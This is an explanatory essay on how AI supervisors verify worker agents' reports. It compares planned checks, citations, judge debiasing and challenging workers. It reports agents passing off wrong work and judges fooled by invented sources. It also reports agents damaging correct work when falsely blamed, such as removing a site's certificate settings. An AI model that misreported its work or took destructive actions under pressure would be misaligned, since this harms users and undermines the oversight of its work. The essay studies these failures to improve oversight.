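Planned checks helped most where a program could run them. On the news questions, nearly all the checks were instructions for a model, and more wrong work got through. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the general verifier beat planned checks on these questions by 10 percentage points when OpenAI's o3 was the supervisor and by 14 when Claude Sonnet 4 was.

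The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, the planned checks passed 31 of the 74 hard programming solutions, and 17 of those 31 were wrong. They rejected 16 of the 30 correct solutions. In olympiad maths, about 58% of the answers that passed were wrong. The checks improved the final answers, probably by catching errors early enough for another attempt, but a supervisor that treated a pass as proof that an answer was right would still be over-trusting.

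Planned checks use extra tokens, because the supervisor has to write them, and they make the user wait longer. With planned checks, workers averaged 2.28 attempts on the hard programming tasks, compared with 1.11 under the general verifier. Planned checks cost only around a tenth of a cent more per task than using a single agent. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the supervisor and GPT-4o mini for the workers, so the error rates may be out of date.

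These checks examined what the worker handed over. For the software tests in the first example, the supervisor could plan a program that counts the results in the test log, which would find 20 instead of the expected 40. This requires a log that the worker can't edit, but it uses only evidence the supervisor can access.

### Reports that carry their evidence

Some claims can't be tested by a program, such as a statement about what a news article says. In SearchSwarm, Lan and colleagues require workers to include source links in their reports, which a supervisor can use to check such claims. They instruct workers to cite a source only if it states or directly implies the claim, and tell them that an invalid citation is "strictly worse than none". A worker that has seen only a search engine's preview of a page must say so.

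The supervisor seems to make some use of the links in its workers' reports. On one benchmark, 26.4% of its tool calls opened web pages and 11.1% ran searches, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the supervisor following those links. In one run, three workers separately gave the same Australian motorway as an answer. The supervisor found that one clue about the builders didn't quite fit, and sent two more workers to check before accepting it.

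It isn't clear how much the citations contribute. On 200 difficult questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without delegation, 50.0% when it could delegate, and 57.7% with all of SearchSwarm's instructions. Those instructions also cover when to delegate and how to write a brief, and Lan and colleagues didn't test the citation rule separately. They also didn't count how many false claims the supervisor caught by opening a link.

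To teach supervisors to check, they also paired a strong supervisor with weaker workers when collecting training examples. They reasoned that unreliable reports would force the supervisor to verify more carefully, and that a model trained on these examples would learn the habit. Because they mixed these examples with others, the effect of this step is also unknown.

Citations make reports longer, so workers use more tokens, and supervisors use up some of the context that delegation was meant to save when they open the cited pages. Supervisors can usually check evidence that is on a public web page. But a claim like "I read all 240 proofs" is about what the worker did, and only the record of its run can confirm it.

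Citations may do more harm than good if nobody opens them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one cited an invented study or used other signs of scholarship. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 78.8% of pairs, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B did so in 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Unlike SearchSwarm's supervisor, these judges could not open sources.

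### Asking the judge to correct its own bias

Yin and colleagues also tested two remedies that need no new evidence. One adds a warning to the judge's instructions, for example that confident answers aren't necessarily true. The other has the judge make a decision, check it for signs of bias, and decide again.

For confidence, they took questions about common misconceptions and rewrote the wrong answer to sound certain and the right one to sound unsure. One wrong answer began, "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer:

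| Judge | Wrong answer's advantage | No help | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident tone | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident tone | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented sources | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented sources | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Invented sources | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

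Both remedies removed about half of the two weaker judges' errors on confident answers. Opus 4.6 made only five errors in 500 pairs without any help. This is encouraging, but the questions come from a public benchmark about facts that a large model may well know. A supervisor, by contrast, can't know whether all 40 tests passed if it hasn't seen the test log.

The benchmark is also seriously limited because the confident answer in every pair was wrong, so a judge that always preferred the unsure answer would have scored 100%. The remedies may have made judges better at ignoring tone or more suspicious of confidence. A supervisor that distrusts confidence would refuse good reports, since most true reports also sound confident. To distinguish these effects, Yin and colleagues would have needed pairs in which the confident answer was right.

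Self-critique worked less well against invented sources because the judge could identify a problem and still justify its decision. In one case, it had chosen an answer based on a fraudulent paper about vaccines and autism. Its critique correctly described the fraud, but the judge concluded that it had made the choice for relevance and kept that answer. Self-critique corrected 28 of Opus 4.6's 106 errors on invented sources, while the warning corrected 62.

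A warning takes only a few sentences, and self-critique takes two more passes through the model for every decision. Both take much less compute than rerunning a long job, but with either one, a supervisor that lacks the facts still can't tell that a confident report is false.

### Why questioning the worker is a weak check

A supervisor that doubts a report might challenge the worker. This helps only if workers back down more often when they are wrong than when they are right, and many models back down when they are right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured how models respond to mistaken blame with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but somebody blamed it for a later problem. The agent could find supporting evidence in its files, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in outside systems it couldn't reach. The right response was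 to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs. The rate ranged from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate's settings even though it recognised that there was no replacement and that removing them would cut off secure access to the site.

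Stronger models often cited the evidence in favour of their work and then did damage anyway, much like the judges in Brown's study that found the right verdict and then deferred to an expert. Accusations backed by authority did more harm than any other kind of pressure, which is a problem for supervisors because they have authority over their workers. Agents were less likely to cite evidence and stand by work they had just finished than work they had taken over with its records, although the average damage was slightly lower for work they had just finished.

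The accusations in these tasks were mostly stronger than "are you sure?", and Mao and colleagues didn't test justified accusations. But suppose a challenged worker withdraws 60% of its wrong reports and 40% of its right ones. (GPT-5.6 Sol at least partly accepted blame for correct work in 41% of runs.) If 20 of 100 reports are wrong, challenging all 100 makes the worker withdraw 12 wrong reports and 32 right ones.

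A supervisor can challenge a worker with a single message, but the challenge can damage the user's work. A verifier's refusal could cause the same damage. If a developer sent refused work back to the agents in Zhang's trial, the agents would be told that the 16 correct shop results were wrong. Asking for the test log is safer than saying the work is wrong, because it doesn't require the worker to change anything.

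Mao and colleagues also tested protections for the worker, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without protections, the two models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. The rate was 13.2% under a rule that they must find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. It was 11.9% with software that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again, and 10.8% with a version that blocked them only when the agent seemed to be giving in. Again, every accusation was false, so the test could not penalise too much caution. An agent that never changed anything would have scored perfectly, even though it would also leave real mistakes uncorrected when a supervisor found them.

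### Proposals from *Intelligent AI Delegation*

The framework by Tomašev and colleagues would fit a supervisor's checks to the task and adjust them as conditions change. In very uncertain situations, a person would step in as problems arise instead of at a fixed checkpoint. Jain's team successfully tested a similar approach, sending only low-confidence judgements to people, but it relied on a tested confidence score, which a supervisor wouldn't have for an unfamiliar worker.

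The framework also calls for stricter controls on actions that can't be undone. Mao's trial directly tested one such control, software that blocked irreversible actions, though only against false accusations. This control delays the user whenever the agent needs a second confirmation.

Another proposal is "dynamic cognitive friction". Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain of agents, each will pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if its meaning has drifted. They want agents to detect when a request is ambiguous enough to question, and then check with the sender or a person. The proposal concerns instructions passed down the chain, but a supervisor could treat reports passed up it in the same way, for example by stopping when "probably passes" in one report has become "passes" in the next. None of these trials tested this, so it isn't known how many errors it would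 catch or how often agents would stop unnecessarily.

In the framework, the cost of checking is part of the decision to delegate. A supervisor can do a job itself, give it to a worker whose abilities it knows, or try a new worker, and each choice needs a different amount of monitoring. For critical work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that monitoring an AI worker closely enough could cost more than giving the job to a person. The trials can't show whether it would, because their cost figures include the models' tokens but not the time of the people who would handle refused or doubtful work.
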